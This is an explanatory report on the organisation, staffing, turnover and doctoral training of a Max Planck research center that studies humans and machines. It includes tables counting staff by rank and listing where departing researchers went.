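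The Center has also tried to bring other researchers together around these subjects. According to the Institute's *Conferences*, the Center held its Machine+Behavior Conference in April 2024 and again on 18 and 19 May 2026, both at Harnack House in Berlin. In between, it organised meetings on creativity and on how different cultures perceive AI. Rahwan, Bonnefon and Shariff, who wrote the science fiction science article, chaired the 2026 conference. The Machine+Behavior Conference's call for posters focused especially on generative AI and invited work from behavioural science, economics, cultural evolution and complex systems research.

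Hertwig's center at the Institute also studies people and machines. In October 2026 two of its researchers, Julian Berger and Stefan Herzog, published a new analysis of 74 studies of human–AI teams. Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) does not mention any involvement by Rahwan's center. An earlier review of the same studies had found that teams did worse on average than the better partner alone. Berger and Herzog's team found that this tended to reverse when the AI explained its recommendations and people also learned afterwards whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback, and none compared participants with and without it, so new experiments are needed to establish whether the feedback made the difference.

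## Who has worked at the Center, and how it is organised

The Center sorts its projects into five themes but has no separate research groups to match them. Rahwan is the only head the Institute's charts list under the Center. Most of the scientists below him are postdoctoral researchers who stay for a few years. Of the 29 people on its staff at some point between 2020 and September 2023, 15 had left by the end of that period.

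### A center without separate groups

The Institute has research groups with their own heads, but they are separate from its research centers. The Institute's chart of June 2026 includes Benedikt Poser's group on the physics of brain scanning and Laurel Raffington's on social disparities and child development. The editorial of the Institute's *Research Report 2017–2019/20* also counted the new Center and four new research groups separately. The Center's home page in May 2026 showed papers, events and press coverage but no groups.

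A theme at the Center is a research question and not a team, so one person can work on several. The lists of authors on its papers give a better idea of who leads a project. In this kind of research the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last author is often the senior scientist who supervised it. Rahwan's staff page has a selection of his publications, 18 of them from 2020 or later. He is first author of only two of these, both written with Bonnefon. Four of the Center's researchers, Nils Köbis, Levin Brinkmann, Mengchen Dong and Niccolò Pescetelli, are first authors of seven. Brinkmann was still a predoctoral fellow shortly before "Machine culture" came out under his name. (The Rahwan who is second author of the delegation study is Z. Rahwan, not the director.)

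This is a selection of Rahwan's own papers, so it leaves out anything his staff published without him. It still shows that junior researchers can lead large projects at the Center. The Institute's job advertisement of August 2026 is consistent with this, offering the new postdoctoral fellow money for their own research ideas and help from research engineers, with Rahwan as direct supervisor. In a department with group leaders, a postdoc would normally answer to one of them.

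The arrangement makes it easy to combine people from different fields for one project, but it leaves a lot of supervision to Rahwan, who has had other duties. An MIT biography from after June 2020 describes him as the Institute's managing director, without giving the dates of his term. Another drawback may be that researchers can lead a project but not a formal group, and leading a group is useful experience for anyone who wants to become a professor.

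### Disciplines and ranks

In January 2020 the Max Planck Institute for Human Development (2020) listed mathematics, computer science, economics, machine learning, political science, psychology and physics as the fields of the Center's researchers. By 2023 the Institute had sorted the disciplines into three groups and described the Center as neither a traditional computer science department nor a traditional behavioural science one:

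- Computer and data scientists build the systems that the Center studies and the tools to measure them.
- Behavioural and cognitive scientists contribute experiments and theories of how people act. The Center wanted psychologists with quantitative training, political scientists, economists, biologists and anthropologists.
- Physicists and statistical modellers bring methods that the average computer scientist lacks, such as the mathematics of networks and of systems that change over time.

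The report's wording was that the Center "employs (or will employ)" such people, so the list was partly a hiring plan.

The careers of individual researchers show this mix of backgrounds. Brinkmann studied physics at Göttingen and later took a doctorate in computational social science, according to the Silbersalz Festival's *Dr. Levin Brinkmann*. In between, he developed an AI assistant for professional stylists at a fashion start-up, according to the Harvard metaLAB's *Levin Brinkmann*. Thomas Müller, one of his co-authors on "Machine culture", has a doctorate in psychology and has people play games with artificial languages to study how communication evolves. Hiromu Yakura, who leads the Japanese-funded project on AI and social norms, took his doctorate at the University of Tsukuba and held fellowships from Google and Microsoft Research, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* page at the Max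 Planck Institute for Human Development.

The scientific staff includes predoctoral fellows, who are working towards a doctorate; postdoctoral fellows, who already have one; and research scientists, who are more experienced. The Center also has associate research scientists, who have jobs elsewhere but keep a formal tie to it, and visiting researchers.

### The first team

Some of Rahwan's first colleagues in Berlin had worked with him for years. Manuel Cebrian, his colleague from the Media Lab, stayed at the Center until 2022. Nick Obradovich had already written with Rahwan in 2018. "Machine behaviour" has Rahwan, Cebrian and Obradovich as its first three authors, and the three also published together under the Center's name. Alex Rutherford, another early researcher, had published with Rahwan and Cebrian in 2013 on the limits of mobilising people through social networks.

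The Institute's report does not name the members who came from MIT. Edmond Awad, first author of the Moral Machine paper, took a job at the University of Exeter and was an associate and visitor at the Center rather than a regular member of staff. These names identify part of the founding team but are too few to count its members by rank.

### The team from 2020 to 2023

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Research Team 2020-2022/23* (2023), last updated in September 2023, allows a full count for the next period and gives a date for each departure.

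| Rank | Listed | Left by September 2023 | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, including the director and the research coordinator | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Postdoctoral fellows | 19 | 11 | 8 |
| Predoctoral fellows | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total staff | 29 | 15 | 14 |
| Associate research scientists | 4 | – | – |
| Visiting researchers | 7 | – | – |

The 40 entries stand for 36 people. Awad appears as both an associate and a visitor, and three former postdocs also appear as associates.

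The total of 29 covers more than three years, so the Center may never have had that many people at once. The 14 who remained are a better guide to its size. They would make up roughly a tenth of the 136 scientific staff the Institute reported for the period up to March 2023.

The list also leaves out some people who contributed to the research. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) gives the Center as the affiliation of its co-authors D. Gezerli and K. V. Kleist, but neither is on the list. They may have been students or interns, who have no category there. The Center does employ students. A job notice from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Student Research Assistants for the Study of Human-Machine Interactions*, offered them 15 to 20 hours of work a week. Obradovich is missing too, which suggests either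 that he left very early or that the list has gaps.

### Who works there in 2026

In 2023 the Institute referred readers to a current staff list on the Center's website, but the home page had none in May 2026. The 2025 version of *People at the MPI for Human Development* lists the whole Institute by surname and does not show who belongs to which center. Counting the Center's staff by rank for 2026 would therefore require going through individual pages, and any total would be a minimum.

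Those pages show that Yakura is a postdoctoral researcher and Raluca Rilla a predoctoral fellow. Brinkmann has become a research scientist. The Machine+Behavior Conference's *Ma+Be26* page offers another clue in its programme committee, which consisted of Yakura, Ali Alhosseini, Bramantyo Supriyatno, Chaewon Yun, Qiankun Zhong and Neele Engelmann. Only Engelmann was on the 2020–2023 team list. This would fit a team that has largely changed since then, but the conference page gives no affiliations for the committee, and some members may work elsewhere. (Alhosseini, at least, was in the Institute's directory in 2025.)

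### Where people went

The team list gives the next employer of 11 of the 15 people who left. The dates show when the Institute first recorded them in their new positions.

| Researcher | Date | Next employer |
|---|---|---|
| Niccolò Pescetelli | September 2021 | New Jersey Institute of Technology |
| Indrajeet Patil | September 2021 | esqLABS, a German company |
| Jason S. Zhang | November 2021 | ASOS, an online fashion retailer |
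| Jiejun Hu | January 2022 | Lancaster University Leipzig |
| Manuel Cebrian | June 2022 | Universidad Carlos III de Madrid |
| Jason Bassett | July 2022 | Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute |
| Victor Klockmann | September 2022 | University of Würzburg |
| Alicia von Schenk | September 2022 | University of Würzburg |
| Leonardo N. Ferreira | October 2022 | University of Oxford |
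| Vahid Satarifard | February 2023 | Yale University |
| Inho Hong | March 2023 | Chonnam National University, South Korea |

Eight of the eleven went to universities, two to companies and one to a public research institute. The list gives no next employer for Rutherford, Xiangnan Feng and Tamer Ajaj, who left in December 2022, or for Agnieszka Czaplicka, who left in April 2023. More than half of all the leavers stayed in academic research, even if none of these four did.

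Some have since been promoted, and others have left. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Work With Us* page has short testimonials from five former colleagues. Köbis is now a professor at the University of Duisburg-Essen, where he studies how people understand algorithms. Von Schenk holds a chair in the economics of AI and human behaviour at Würzburg. Tobias Werner, who was still a postdoc at the Center in September 2023, is a lecturer at the University of Southampton. The other two testimonials are anonymous, but the positions listed, an assistant professorship at Chonnam and a senior lectureship at Exeter, match those of Hong and Awad.

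All five have university jobs and warmly praise Rahwan or the Center. The page is good evidence that they hold these positions, but it exists to attract applicants, so it doesn't reliably show what the Center is like to work for. It also makes an academic career look more certain than it is, since it lists nobody who went to a company. The Institute's *Alumni* page for Hertwig's center is more informative, because it gives the dates when former researchers worked there and includes people who left academia, such as a postdoc who became a machine learning engineer at Adobe.

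### Why people leave, and what it costs

The postdoctoral job advertised in August 2026 lasts three years. If every postdoc had such a contract and none were renewed, about a third would leave each year. The loss of 11 out of 19 postdocs by September 2023 is therefore not in itself a sign of trouble. Postdoctoral jobs are meant to prepare people for their next job, and becoming a professor usually means moving to a university. Turnover also lets Rahwan hire for new skills. As the Center's projects moved towards training language models, he could look for people with experience in it.

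The departures of more senior people probably did the Center more harm. Apart from Rahwan and the research coordinator, Yvonne Bialek, the top category of the team list has five people: Cebrian, Köbis, Pescetelli, Rutherford and Ivan Soraperra. Three of them had gone by the end of 2022, and Köbis has left since. Such people would normally train newcomers and keep a line of research going from one postdoc to the next. The Center has no permanent groups, so there is no obvious successor when a senior researcher leaves.

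Projects can also outlast contracts. The delegation study took about three years, so a postdoc hired at the start on a three-year contract could have left before publication. Researchers often finish papers after moving to their next job, but they have to fit the work around teaching and new projects.

The Center reduces these losses by keeping ties with people who leave. Hong, Klockmann and von Schenk all became associates, and Köbis wrote that he looked forward to staying affiliated. A few people have stayed longer, including Brinkmann, who went from predoctoral fellow to research scientist. But much of the continuity comes from Rahwan, and from Bonnefon and Shariff, who are employed elsewhere but have worked with him since before the Center existed.

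### Doctoral training

The Center trains few doctoral students. It listed three predoctoral fellows for 2020 to 2023, compared with 19 postdocs. Predoctoral fellows can still work on its main projects. Rilla, for example, is third author of the delegation study.

Doctoral students do their research at the Institute but receive their degrees from a university. Brinkmann, for instance, received his from the Technical University of Berlin, where Rahwan is an honorary professor of electrical engineering and computer science.

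Students can also join a research school, which offers a structured doctoral programme across several institutions. In 2023 the Institute took part in three, on the life course (LIFE), computational psychiatry, and cognition, so none was mainly about AI and society.

Raluca Rilla's page at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development lists her in the International Max Planck Research School on Learning, Institutions, and Future Evolution. The initials again spell LIFE, so this is probably the same school under a new name, which is much closer to the Center's interest in institutions and cultural evolution. The Institute reported in 2026 that LIFE had become permanent. The Institute also has a central office to support doctoral candidates, which should help the Center's students because there are so few of them.

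The Center can recruit postdoctoral researchers through the Max Planck Artificial Intelligence Network. The network position advertised in August 2026 is full-time and starts no later than February 2027. The successful applicant will have access to advanced AI chips at the Max Planck Society's computing facility, which are needed for training language models.
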